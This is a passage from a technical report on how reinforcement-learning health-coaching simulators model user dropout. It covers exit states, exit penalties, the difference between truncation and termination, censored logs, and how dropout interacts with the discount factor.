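| | Daily: chance of following | Daily: followed per 100 days | Every other day: chance of following | Every other day: followed per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
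| φ = 0.5 | 27% | 27 | 43% | 21 |
| φ = 0.8 | 5% | 5 | 25% | 12 |

The first patient recovers overnight from much of the burden, so a coach that asks every day gets more done. The second carries most of the burden into the next day, so daily asking wears that patient out. A coach that considers only today's expected reward would ask both patients every day, because on any single day asking has a higher expected reward than not asking.

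To create plausible simulated patients, Pulick and colleagues fitted the model to a micro-randomized trial in which 16 office workers received a prompt to stand up, a prompt to take a short walk, or no prompt each hour for up to four working weeks. The fit suggests that prompts, especially those to walk, are a burden and that following them raises engagement. But the trial didn't measure engagement, so the researchers inferred it from which prompts people followed. They also treated hour-to-hour effects as day-to-day effects. They say that they used the data to obtain plausible parameters and did not test the model against alternatives.

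### What planning gained with the synthetic patients

They drew 100 synthetic patients from the fitted model and simulated each one 25 times. The coach could choose standing, walking, nothing, or an invented "motivating" action that earned no reward and caused no burden but, in most conditions, raised engagement when the patient followed it. Their algorithm, UCB-BOLD, estimates each patient's parameters as it goes, favours actions whose effects are uncertain, and uses the estimates to plan ahead. They compared it with fixed and random policies, a bandit that ignored future engagement, and two versions of Q-learning, which learns the value of actions by trial and error without a model of the patient.

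The main experiment ran for 730 days with a discount factor of 0.8, over 16 combinations of rewards and strengths of the motivating action. The score is *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible policy, scaled so that random choices score about 1. These are averages for the patients whom each algorithm served worst:

| | Worst half | Worst tenth | Worst twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-BOLD | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
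| Better of the two Q-learners | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Bandit | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Always suggest standing | 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.20 |

Typically, a fixed policy or the bandit was close to the best possible for 30 to 40% of patients, because one action was nearly always right for them. When walking prompts gave twice the reward of standing prompts and the motivating action did nothing, always suggesting a walk even had a lower median regret than UCB-BOLD. The gains from planning came from the other patients, so a modeller who compared only medians could miss most of those gains.

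Three further experiments varied the conditions. Over 180 days instead of 730, the ranking stayed much the same, although Q-learning fell further behind because it needs more data. The third experiment varied the discount factor from 0, where only today counts, to 0.98, where the horizon is about 50 days. The bandit did well at low values, and UCB-BOLD's advantage grew with the horizon.

The fourth experiment is the closest to dropout. The model contains no exit, and Pulick and colleagues put a penalty for low engagement into the reward instead:

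reward = value of the recommendation, if followed − β / (1 + exp(E − β₀))

With β = 3 and β₀ = −2, the coach receives a daily penalty of 0.36 for a patient with an engagement of 0 and 2.64 for one with an engagement of −4. It receives a reward of 1 when a patient follows a standing prompt. The experiments varied β from 0 to 3, with β₀ at −2 or −4. UCB-BOLD did well throughout, while the bandit got worse as the penalty grew, particularly on the patients where it already did worst.

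The penalty gives the coach a reason to keep engagement up, but it models dropout poorly because a patient at −4 can recover and start earning rewards again, whereas a person who has deleted the app usually cannot be reached. The penalty also gives badly disengaged patients a negative value. If a modeller added exits without changing the reward, the coach might gain by losing these patients, depending on the value assigned to the state after exit.

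These results probably also overstate how well UCB-BOLD would do with real people. It assumes the same equations that generated the simulated patients, and it receives their exact engagement level every day. A real app would have to ask users about their engagement, and the least engaged are the least likely to answer.

### A threshold or a hazard

Of the three designs, only StepCountJITAI has users who leave, and it uses a threshold. The alternative is to let the coach's actions change the weekly or daily hazard and decide each exit by a random draw, as in the models of the previous two sections. The same risk D can serve both. Suppose the daily hazard h follows

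ln(h / (1 − h)) = −5 + 4D

With three wrongly tailored messages in a row, the two rules give:

| | Risk | Threshold rule | Hazard that day | Still active under the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first | 0.4 | Everyone stays | 3% | 97% |
| After the second | 0.8 | Everyone stays | 14% | 83% |
| After the third | 1 | Everyone leaves | 27% | 61% |

The threshold rule is easy to follow and takes past mistakes into account. However, the first two mistakes never make a user drop out, and the third always does. A policy that observes D may learn to let it rise to just below the threshold, which would be dangerous with real users, whose thresholds are unknown. The rule also leaves out users who quit for reasons unrelated to the coach, such as illness, a new job or reaching their goal, so it cannot reproduce the attrition curve of a group that receives no messages. Under the hazard above,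 by contrast, 43% of users leave within twelve weeks even if D stays at 0.

A hazard that depends only on yesterday's message does not reflect whether the user has had a bad two weeks, so it needs a variable such as D, H or a message count to carry that history forward. A hazard also makes dropout risk rise gradually with messages, which may be wrong if people tolerate many messages and then quit suddenly. Because dropout is partly random, a learning algorithm needs more simulated episodes to identify which messages cause it.

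Replacing the threshold in StepCountJITAI with this hazard would also expose a problem in the original rules. Silence leaves the risk D unchanged, so a user with a risk of 1 would face a 27% hazard every day, and only 4% of such users would remain after ten days of silence. If D instead fell by a tenth on each silent day, 43% would remain. The threshold hides this problem because changes in risk during silence have no effect until the next bad message arrives.

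A more complete version might be

ln(h / (1 − h)) = aⱼ + u + g₁D + g₂H + g₃S

where aⱼ is the constant for day j, u is the user's frailty, and S is the number of days since the last message. A positive g₂ lets too many messages drive people away even when each one is well chosen, and a positive g₃ lets neglect do so. The constants aⱼ can come from an attrition curve, but the g coefficients are harder to obtain. Ordinary logs can mislead, because a coach that messages people who have gone quiet will make messages look harmful. The Drink Less trial avoids this by randomising, and its result suggests trying values of g₂ and g₃ close to zero as well as larger ones that offset each other.

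The simulated coach should not see D or H, since no real app can measure them directly. When Karine and colleagues hid both from their learners, methods that estimate the value of each action in each state did drastically worse, while methods that adjust the policy directly lost much less performance. An algorithm that did best when it could see D and H could therefore be the wrong choice for a real app.

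## Coding a user's exit as an absorbing state

A hazard determines when a simulated user leaves. The modeller must separately choose what value the departure has for the coach, and this choice can determine whether a trained policy keeps users or drives them away.

The usual construction adds a state called "gone" to the Markov decision process. Each week, a user in state s who receives action a moves to "gone" with probability h(s, a), and otherwise moves to an ordinary state. "Gone" is an *absorbing state*, so nobody who enters it comes back, whatever the coach does. The coach collects a fixed reward c for every week a user spends in "gone". If the simulator ends the episode at exit, as StepCountJITAI does, c is zero.

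The *value* V(s) of a state is the return that the best policy can expect from then on. The *Bellman equation* splits it into this week's reward and the value of whatever comes next:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ(1 − h(s, a)) · E[V(s′)] + γh(s, a) · V(gone) }

V(gone) = c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

Here s′ is the next state of a user who stays, and E averages over the possible next states. In a programme of fixed length, the sum for V(gone) stops at the last week. (An episode that stops because the study is over needs different treatment, since that user has not left.)

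According to the equation, raising the hazard by one percentage point changes the value of the coach's action by 0.01γ(V(gone) − E[V(s′)]). For example, if γ is 1 and V(gone) is 0, the increase lowers the action's value by 0.1 when the expected value of a user who stays is 10, and raises it by 0.02 when that expected value is −2.

### How a negative reward makes leaving profitable

Suppose the average user of a walking programme gains 400 steps a day. To make users comparable, the modeller subtracts this average from each user's gain and counts the result in thousands of steps. A user who gains 200 steps a day then contributes a reward of −0.2 each week. With ten weeks left, that user's total reward is −2 if they stay and 0 if they leave, so the coach scores higher by losing someone it has helped to walk more. Without the subtraction, the same user would contribute 0.2 each week, for a total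 of 2 if they stayed.

Penalties can also make rewards negative, such as the one Pulick and colleagues used for low engagement. A penalty for each message is less dangerous, as long as the coach can send nothing and receive zero reward.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this result for idealised learning agents. When the probabilities that an agent assigns to its possible next observations add up to less than one, the paper treats the missing probability as the chance of death. This is equivalent to adding a death state with zero reward. Agents seek that state if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive, a result that *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) restates. A modeller who leaves out the exit state therefore still gives exit a value, which is zero.

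The problem is well known in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a "survival bias" when learned rewards are always positive and a "termination bias" when they are always negative. Both arise because the software implicitly gives the terminal state a reward of zero. These biases can also make an algorithm look better than it is. For example, an algorithm that always prolongs episodes will score well on a task where the goal is to stay alive, even if it has learned nothing else.

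*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests, includes a pair of tasks that expose an algorithm's built-in bias toward continuing or ending an episode. In both tasks, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep going in the first task and leave at once in the second. An algorithm that does the same thing in both is biased. A modeller can run this check on a coaching simulator in a few minutes by temporarily setting the reward for every active week to +1 and then to −1.

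### Changing what an exit is worth

There are several ways to stop the coach from profiting when the low responder leaves. Suppose the coach can either send its usual messages, which yield −0.2 a week with a 5% weekly hazard, or pester the user, which yields −0.3 with a 50% hazard. Exits happen at the end of a week, and there are ten weeks left. The user stays for 8.0 weeks on average under the usual messages and 2.0 weeks under pestering. The expected totals without discounting are:

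| | Usual messages | Pestering |
|---|---|---|
| Exit worth zero | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Add 0.4 to every active week | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| One-off penalty of 1 for leaving early | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| One-off penalty of 3 for leaving early | −2.7 | −3.6 |
| −0.4 for every week after leaving | −2.4 | −3.8 |

Adding 0.4 to the reward for each week before exit reverses the subtraction of the average and makes the usual messages the better choice. Subtracting 0.4 for each week after exit instead leads to the same choice, because it makes both totals lower by 4 than the first method does, or 0.4 for each of the ten weeks. Both versions assume that people who leave return to their old step count.

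Adding a constant to the reward for every active week can change which policy scores best, because it rewards the coach for each week that a user stays. Suppose one policy gains 100 steps a day with a 3% weekly dropout hazard, and another gains 400 with an 8% hazard. If reward is measured in thousands of daily steps, the first policy's expected total over ten weeks is 0.9 and the second's is 2.8. If the modeller adds more than about 1.2 to every active week, the first policy scores higher, and the coach learns to keep users active without helping them much.

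A one-off *exit penalty* is easy to add, but its size is hard to choose. In the example, it has to exceed about 1.6 before the coach stops pestering. It is also the same whether a user leaves in week 1 or week 9, although the earlier exit is usually a much larger loss. In a programme with no end date and no discounting, everyone eventually leaves, so the penalty lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

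Modellers who apply a penalty for each week after exit should check that the software adds up the penalties. With γ = 0.9, a weekly penalty of 0.4 gives "gone" a value of −0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = −4, but a program that applies the penalty once and then ends the episode gives it a value of only −0.4. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) uses the same sum in imitation learning, where it proposed learning a reward for the absorbing state. Its method was much less stable with the closed formula than when the algorithm computed the values recursively. The paper also adds an indicator to the state, set to 1 after exit and 0 before, to distinguish the absorbing state from ordinary ones.

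### Benefits that continue after exit

Some people keep walking after they delete the app. A *terminal value* includes this benefit in the coach's return by making V(gone) depend on the user's state at exit and the time left. Suppose a user who has gained 200 steps a day, now counted without subtracting the average, leaves with nine weeks to go. Staying would have added 1.8 to the coach's return. If the gain shrinks by 20% a week after exit, it still adds about 0.7, so the departure lowers the return by 1.1.

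If the modeller assumes that the gain never shrinks, the coach loses no reward when the user leaves. Even a small penalty for each message would then make the coach's total reward higher when it loses the user, as before. The rate of decline should therefore come from data if possible, such as the step counts of people who stopped using the app but still wear their trackers. Without such data, a fast decline is the safer assumption, although it rewards the coach for keeping people who have finished with it.

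A single terminal value can also be wrong if users leave for different reasons. *Addressing reward bias* raises this objection to learning one reward for the absorbing state, since an agent may end an episode in several ways, only some of which complete the task. A simulator of a walking intervention could have one exit state for e-attainers, who leave because they have met their goals, and another for everyone else. The coach would then lose little reward when an e-attainer leaves but would still have reason to keep a discouraged user.

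### When users can return

A permanent exit is a poor model of an app like Carrot Rewards, where many users came back after a break. For such an app, the modeller can replace "gone" with a dormant state that users leave with probability ρ each week. If dormant weeks earn nothing, the value of the state is

V(dormant) = γρV(active) / (1 − γ(1 − ρ))

where V(active) is the value of a user who has just returned. With γ = 0.95, ρ = 0.05 and V(active) = 10, a dormant user is worth about 4.9. A simulator with permanent exits would set this to zero and overstate the loss by almost half of the user's value. The resulting policy would probably be too cautious.

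*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) analyses a dormant state for users of apps that earn revenue from content. A user's satisfaction is the sum of past experiences, and an active user is more likely to continue when satisfaction is higher. An absent user returns with the same probability multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, and a factor of 0 makes exits permanent. The app can't influence satisfaction during an absence. Absences affect the choice of the best policy in the same way as a heavier discount on later revenue.

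They found that making users less likely to return lowers revenue but can increase engagement under the best policy, because keeping users satisfied then matters more. A coach trained on users who come back too easily may therefore do too little to keep them. In their simplest setting, the best policy for some users is to always show the most profitable content, even as their satisfaction keeps falling. A coach could behave similarly if its reward counted steps but ignored annoyance.

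Two of their assumptions don't fit health coaching well. A coach can often message dormant users, so ρ should depend on what it sends. Dormant users also have health outcomes, so their reward needs to be on the same scale as active users'. Otherwise a low responder with a negative weekly reward would be worth more to the coach dormant than active.

### How much a coach may experiment on new users

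A coaching algorithm learns which messages work partly by trying ones that may not. Each trial can reduce that week's reward. It also reduces expected future reward by the added dropout hazard multiplied by the value of keeping the user. If an untested message raises the hazard from 2% to 4%, this second loss is 0.2 for a user worth 10 but only 0.04 for a low responder worth 2. Other things being equal, an algorithm that maximises total reward will therefore take more risks with the users it helps least.

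Three papers on recommender systems work out the best amount of experimentation when users may leave. In all three, a successful recommendation earns 1, a failure earns 0, and no reward follows an exit. Leaving therefore always forfeits future reward, and the results may not hold for a digital coach whose rewards can be negative.

Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, consider a website that recommends articles to a stream of new users. A user who clicks stays for another article, and one who doesn't click may leave for good. If all users are alike, the best policy always recommends the same category, the one with the highest value of

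P / (Λ(1 − P))

where P is the chance of a click and Λ is the chance of leaving after not clicking. This is the expected number of clicks before the user leaves. For example, a category with a 50% click rate that loses half of the users who don't click earns 2 clicks per user. One with a 40% click rate that loses only a fifth of them earns 3.3, so the less popular category is better.

When there are two types of user and the website can't tell them apart, the best category to recommend may change over time, because each click is evidence about the user's type. In the paper's example, users leave the first time they don't click, and the best policy switches categories at around the seventh article. But fewer than one user in 200 gets that far, so switching adds less than 0.00002 clicks per user. The example proves that always recommending one category can be suboptimal, but gives no reason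 to expect a noticeable gain from switching in practice.

The learning algorithm compares a short list of policies by assigning one complete policy to each new user and recording the total number of clicks. Its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, so the bound on average regret per user falls tenfold when there are a hundred times as many users. This supports testing a few sensible policies across many people instead of trying every possible message on each person, but the guarantee is weak for a trial with 75 participants. The proof for two user types also covers only two categories and users who leave after their first failure.

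The expected loss from an experiment also depends on its timing. Yang, Liu and Ying (2022), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment*, let the chance of leaving depend on the user's reactions to the last two items. In one of their examples, a user leaves only after two dislikes in a row, and the best item has a 90% chance of success. Trying an item with an 80% chance instead lowers the expected number of successes by 1 if the user liked the previous item, but by 10 if the user disliked it, because another dislike would end the visit.

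Their algorithm therefore experiments after a success and chooses cautiously after a failure. Its regret grows logarithmically with the number of visits and was lower in simulations than that of standard bandit methods and Q-learning. For a walking coach, this suggests trying a new kind of message after the user follows a suggestion and returning to a proven kind after the user ignores a suggestion. This rule doesn't always hold, because experimenting can do less harm after a failure if the leaving probabilities follow a different pattern. An exit in this model also ends only the current visit, and the user returns later, so the result is more relevant to keeping someone in a session than to preventing dropout.

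Experimentation can also be unfair even if the exit state is coded correctly. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, assume that the system already knows how each type of user responds to each category, but not the type of a new user. A user leaves at the first dislike. If b is the system's belief about the user's type, p(b, k) is the chance that the user likes category k, and b′ is the updated belief after a like, then the value of the best policy is

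V(b) = maxₖ p(b, k) · (1 + V(b′))

In coaching terms, their main example could involve keen and reluctant users in equal numbers. Keen users like running suggestions 95% of the time and walking suggestions 79% of the time. For reluctant users, the figures are 10% and 81%. The expected numbers of likes are:

| | Keen users | Reluctant users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggest walking | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
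| Always suggest running | 19.0 | 0.1 | 9.6 |

A policy based only on the next reaction always suggests walking, which has an 80% chance of success with a new user. The best policy always suggests running, and 90% of reluctant users leave after the first suggestion. Giving up on half of the users produces the highest average. Neither a negative reward nor a shrinking denominator causes this, because exits are worth zero and the average includes everyone who arrives. A modeller should therefore check results separately for each type of user, and may need to set a minimum result for each.

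Keinan and Ben-Porat also prove that, when the types differ clearly enough, the best policy eventually settles on one category and stops experimenting. In their simulations, uncertainty about a user's type fell quickly, so most of the useful experimentation happened early. Early experiments also risk the most, because losing a new user usually means losing the most remaining value.

These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that users leave for good after one dislike, which Keinan and Ben-Porat acknowledge is unrealistic. Suppose instead that only a fifth of users leave after a dislike. A coach could suggest running once, continue with it if the user likes it, and otherwise switch to walking. Keen users would then give about 92 likes on average, compared with 95 if the coach had known their type from the start. Reluctant users would give about 15, compared with 21. The coach could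 serve both types fairly well because most users would stay after a dislike.

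## Telling the end of the study from the loss of the user in training

A simulated episode can also end while the user is still active, because the simulated study is over. The episode ends in *termination* if the user leaves and in *truncation* if the study ends first. Truncation is the training equivalent of right-censoring, and treating it as an exit in a learning algorithm is the same mistake as counting late joiners as dropouts in a model.

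### Two update targets

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of a state one week at a time. After a week in which a user moves from state s to state s′ and yields reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate of V(s) towards a target y:

If the user left: y = r + γV(gone)

Otherwise, including at truncation: y = r + γV(s′)

If an exit is worth zero, the first target is just r. The second uses the algorithm's own estimate of V(s′), which is called *bootstrapping*. The first target applies whenever a user leaves, even in the final week of the study.

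### What a false exit in week 12 does

Suppose a user yields 1 unit of reward a week and has a 10% chance of leaving at the end of each week, with no other discounting. The expected remaining value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10, both in week 1 and for a user who is still active when the study stops after week 12. Coding the end of the study as the user leaving sets that user's remaining value to 0.

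Now let the coach push the user hard in any week, which yields 1.5 units but raises the chance of leaving to 30%. These are the values of the two choices if the coach makes the best choice in every later week:

| | Usual coaching | Hard push |
|---|---|---|
| Any week, coded correctly | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Week 10, false exit after week 12 | 3.30 | 3.29 |
| Week 11, false exit after week 12 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
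| Week 12, false exit after week 12 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

If a coach is trained on the false exit, it pushes users in the last two weeks. For each user who starts week 11, it collects 2.55 units of reward before the study ends, instead of 1.9. But only 49% of those users are still active afterwards, compared with 81% under the usual coaching, and this drop reduces later reward by 3.2 units. A developer who scores policies on their twelve-week totals would see the gain but not the later loss.

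This failure occurs only if the state shows how far the study has progressed. Without that information, the algorithm learns one value for all weeks. Episodes last 7.2 weeks on average and all seem to end in an exit, so that value is 7.2 instead of the true 10. The error grows as the coach improves, because more users reach the end of the study. If a better coach cut the weekly hazard to 3%, the true value would rise from 10 to 33, but the learned value would rise only from 7.2 to 10.2. The algorithm would then greatly underestimate the benefit of keeping users.

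### Experiments with time limits

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues tested the correction on small puzzles and simulated robots in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In one puzzle, an agent on a grid has three moves to reach a goal worth 50 points or a goal worth 20, and it loses 1 point per move. An agent that treated running out of time as a real ending always headed for the nearest goal, even when that goal was more than three moves away. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere on the grid, which is the best policy if the three-move limit exists only in training.

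With bootstrapping, a one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Pardo and colleagues also studied *experience replay*, in which an algorithm stores past transitions and learns from them repeatedly. In one grid task, a larger store made learning much worse when the algorithm treated time limits as exits, but made almost no difference when it bootstrapped. They argue that the frequency of timeouts changes as the agent's behaviour changes, so the old transitions become misleading.

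Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, repeated the robot comparison with another learning algorithm. Bootstrapping helped most with the two robots that reached the time limit most readily, which fits the arithmetic above. None of these experiments involved simulated people, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much bootstrapping would help a walking coach. In 2026, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* described bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored data.

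Bootstrapping works only if the estimate of V(s′) is reliable, which it may not be if the state includes the week number and every episode stops after week 12. The algorithm then never updates its estimate for week 13. If that estimate started at zero, bootstrapping from it again treats the end of the study as a dropout. If the dropout hazard doesn't depend on the week number, the modeller can fix this by leaving the week number out of the state. Otherwise, the modeller can run some episodes past week 12.

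*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends episodes past their nominal limit until the missing rewards are negligible. In the example, the expected reward still missing after n extra weeks is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.1 after 44 weeks. Extending episodes takes little compute, but it requires dropout hazards for weeks that the original data may not cover.

### How Gymnasium separates the two signals

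Gymnasium is a widely used open-source interface between simulators and learning algorithms. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, gave the algorithm a single signal, `done`, when an episode ended. The reason for the ending was in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. (DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.)

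Since version 0.26 of Gym, the interface has returned two signals, `terminated` and `truncated`. The developers rejected designs that would have let old code keep running, because programmers would then have had no reason to fix it. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct target as:

`vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - terminated) * vf_next_state`

The incorrect version uses `done` instead of `terminated`. The simulator must also set the right flag. In StepCountJITAI, for example, an exit through disengagement should set `terminated`, and reaching day 50 should set `truncated` if the real app will keep coaching after that. Gymnasium can impose the time limit from outside the simulator and set `truncated`, which is safer than writing the limit into the dropout rules.

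Another mistake is to bootstrap from the wrong user. Software that runs many simulated users side by side starts a new user as soon as an episode ends. In older versions of the interface, the main observation then belonged to the new user, and the old user's last observation was in a separate field. An algorithm that read the main observation would have valued a tired user in week 12 as if they had just joined. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* describes a change that returns the old user's final observation first. *rl-triton* (2026) warns that the same mistake can occur in any program that stores episodes end to end, because the value stored after an episode's last step belongs to the next episode.

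### A programme that really ends at week 12

If coaching stops for good after twelve weeks, the end of week 12 is a termination even for users who never quit. The state must then include the time remaining, because the expected future reward from the same user is lower in week 11 than in week 2.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent can wait for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1. After the jump, it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent without a clock can't learn this policy, so the best it can do is never jump.

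The hard push in weeks 11 and 12 is a jump of this kind, and in a programme that really ends it is the correct response to the reward as written. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, give the example of a racing car that would crash just after the finish line, which doesn't matter if the race is over, but a walker's health still matters in week 13. A developer who dislikes the final push can fix it by giving a terminal value to the state in which people finish, as with the benefits that continue after an exit. Training the coach as if the programme continued would make it protect future rewards that it will never receive.

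The coding depends on how long the policy will coach people in real use, not how long the trial lasts. If an app will run indefinitely, the end of its twelve-week trial should be coded as truncation. If everyone has exactly twelve weeks from the day they join, the week number is enough to show the time remaining. If the programme closes for everyone on 30 June, someone who joined in May has less time than someone who joined in April, so the state needs to include the number of weeks left.

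### Rules for logged data

Real records end for more reasons than simulated ones. A useful question is whether the coach could have gone on coaching this person after the record stopped. If so, the ending is a truncation:

| What happened | How to code it |
|---|---|
| The data end while a recent joiner is still active | Truncation |
| The user lost a phone and came back on a new one | No ending; join the two records |
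| The tracker broke, but the user still opens the app | No ending; the steps are missing, not zero |
| The user lost a phone and never came back | Exit, though the coach probably did not cause it |
| The user stopped sharing data but kept using the app | Truncation |
| The user withdrew consent and quit the programme | Exit |

With rolling enrolment, most truncations fall on the date when the data end, so the gap rule needs the same waiting period in the training data as it does for a hazard model. Lost phones are harder to handle because it is rarely possible to tell them from deleted apps using the log alone. The gap rule will count a lost phone as an exit unless there is other evidence, such as a message to the support team. If a user who withdraws consent also has past data deleted, no coding can repair the loss, but the modeller can report how many records were deleted.

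Sometimes a record stops in the middle of a week, so the reward or next state is unknown. The algorithm can't compute a target for that week and should skip it, but the user's earlier weeks are still usable.

Whether skipping missing transitions biases an estimate depends on why the record stopped. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimates from the observed transitions alone remain consistent if the recorded history explains the missingness, but can be biased if the missingness depends on the unseen reward or next state. In a simulation where records were more likely to stop after a high reward, the estimated value of a policy was too low by about 0.6 with either 500 or 1,000 people. The share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value fell from 90% to 82% as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed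 around a biased estimate. Inverse-probability weights on the transitions removed nearly all of the bias.

These weights should apply only to truncated records. Wang and colleagues estimate what a policy would achieve if no record were cut short. If a modeller also treated users' exits as missing data, the result would be the value of a coach whose users cannot leave, and a policy that drove people away would not be penalized for it.

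In an older method for clinical trials, Goldberg and Kosorok (2012, *Q-learning with censored data*) mark a patient's death with a terminal state and the loss of a patient's record with a separate indicator, then apply inverse-probability-of-censoring weights. They assume that the loss is unrelated to the patient's traits and survival time, which is plausible when rolling enrolment cuts a record short but not when a patient withdraws consent.

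### Why a simulator should lose some of its own records

In real data, nobody knows when the censored users would have left, so nobody can check whether an estimator handled them correctly. A simulator can provide that check:

1. Simulate each user until they leave, and store the exit time.
2. Draw a time at which the record stops, from enrolment dates, lost devices and withdrawn consent.
3. Give the estimator only what happened before the earlier of the two times, and whether it was an exit.
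4. Compare the estimate with the stored exit times.

Suppose simulated users have a weekly exit hazard of 10%, and each week the records also stop for 5% of those who stay. Coding every stop as an exit gives an estimated hazard of 14.5% and an estimated value of 6.9 for a user who yields 1 unit a week. A correct analysis should recover a hazard of 10% and a value of 10. The same simulated users can be used to test the learning code. If the estimated value for someone still active after week 12 is near 0, the code is treating the time limit as an exit.

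In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026) tested estimators of how long people stay under a new policy. If an estimator treats censoring (the end of observation) as exit, and the two are independent, its estimate is the true share of users who stay to a given time multiplied by the share of records not censored by then. For example, if 28% of users stay for twelve weeks and 60% of records run that long without being censored, the estimate is 17%, and more data doesn't correct the error.

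They also built a simulation from the logs of a Starbucks app, where the event was a customer's first purchase after an offer, and added artificial censoring that depended on demographics. A standard estimator had a mean squared error of 216.7, compared with 11.8 for a version with censoring weights. The weights removed almost all of the bias, which more than made up for the rise in variance from 3.1 to 10.5. However, each customer received only one offer, so the test doesn't cover a coach that acts every week.

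Wang and colleagues took 4,490 complete records of real patients with sepsis and deleted the later parts of some according to a rule they had written. The existing treatment policy had a value of 1.08 on the complete records. After the deletions, the unweighted estimate was 0.50 and the weighted estimate was 0.99. On the original records, where the true reason for missing data was unknown, the two methods gave 2.36 and 2.38, and there was no way to tell from the data which was closer to the true value.

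The weighted method had an advantage in the sepsis test because its model of missing data used the same kinds of measurement as the deletion rule. A coaching simulator should also include a harder case, in which the chance of losing a record depends on the user's frailty, which is not available to the estimator. Any estimator that relies on recorded traits will probably do worse in this case, and including it lets us measure how much worse.

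## How the chance of dropout shortens the policy's horizon

In the last section's example, a user who yields 1 unit of reward a week and has a 10% weekly chance of leaving was worth 10 units. A user who never leaves is worth the same 10 units to a coach with a discount factor of 0.9. The two figures agree because a constant hazard shrinks future rewards exactly as a discount factor does. If every user leaves with probability h each week, whatever their state and whatever the coach does, and an exit is worth zero, the Bellman equation becomes

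V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ(1 − h) · E[V(s′)] }

The weekly chance of dropout, h, combines with the discount factor γ to give an effective discount factor of γ(1 − h). With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.08, the effective factor is 0.911, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 weeks without dropout to 1 / (1 − 0.911), or about 11 weeks.

The equivalence also holds in the other direction, which justifies the first section's reading of γ as the chance that the process continues. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that, under any policy, each action has the same value whether future rewards are discounted by γ or the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step.

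### A skill that takes weeks to pay off

Suppose a coach can spend a week teaching a user to plan walks around the working day. That week yields 1 unit less than a week of ordinary nudges, but from the next week the skill adds 0.1 a week for as long as the user stays. With g = γ(1 − h), the skill is worth

0.1 × (g + g² + g³ + …) = 0.1g / (1 − g)

| Weekly hazard | Effective discount factor | Horizon in weeks | Value of the skill |
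|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 100 | 9.90 |
| 8% | 0.911 | 11.2 | 1.02 |
| 15% | 0.842 | 6.3 | 0.53 |

Teaching reduces the reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only if the dropout hazard is below about 8.2%. A policy that can distinguish between users will therefore teach those who are more likely to stay and only nudge those who are likely to leave.

It can make sense to withhold the lesson from users who are likely to drop out soon. If the hazard is a fixed trait and the skill is useless outside the app, a user with a 15% weekly hazard stays for less than seven weeks on average and gains from the lesson little more than half of what was given up to teach it. Helping that user take a few good walks would be better.

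But learning the skill may itself make users stay longer. Suppose users yield 1 unit in a week of nudges, and the lesson cuts the weekly dropout hazard from 15% to 8% from the following week. An untaught user is then worth 6.3 units and a taught one 10.4, so teaching is clearly better. Lowering the hazard from 15% to just 13.8% would be enough to justify the lesson. If the modeller is unsure whether the lesson lowers the hazard to 8% or has no effect on it, teaching is still the better choice as long as the chance that it works is more than about one in ten.

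A simulator in which the hazard depends only on fixed traits rules this possibility out. The policy trained on it withholds lessons from users who are likely to leave, they leave at the predicted rate, and the new logs seem to confirm the model. Refitting the hazard model won't reveal the mistake, because those logs contain hardly any high-hazard users who had the lesson. One remedy is to give the lesson to a random share of these users anyway. If their hazard is in fact fixed, each lesson loses about 0.47 units, which is modest compared with the value of testing the assumption.

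### Counting dropout twice

Some modellers choose a discount factor to represent dropout, which is reasonable when simulated users never leave. If the simulator already removes 8% of users a week and the modeller also sets γ to 0.92 to account for dropout, the effective discount factor is 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.846. The horizon falls from 12.5 weeks to 6.5, and the skill's value falls from 1.15 to 0.55. The coach would no longer teach anyone, because it would treat users with an 8% weekly hazard as if their hazard were 15.4%.

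Counting dropout twice can also affect the choice of algorithm. Pulick and colleagues found that a bandit that ignored future engagement did well when the discount factor was low, so a modeller who makes this mistake may wrongly conclude that planning isn't worthwhile.

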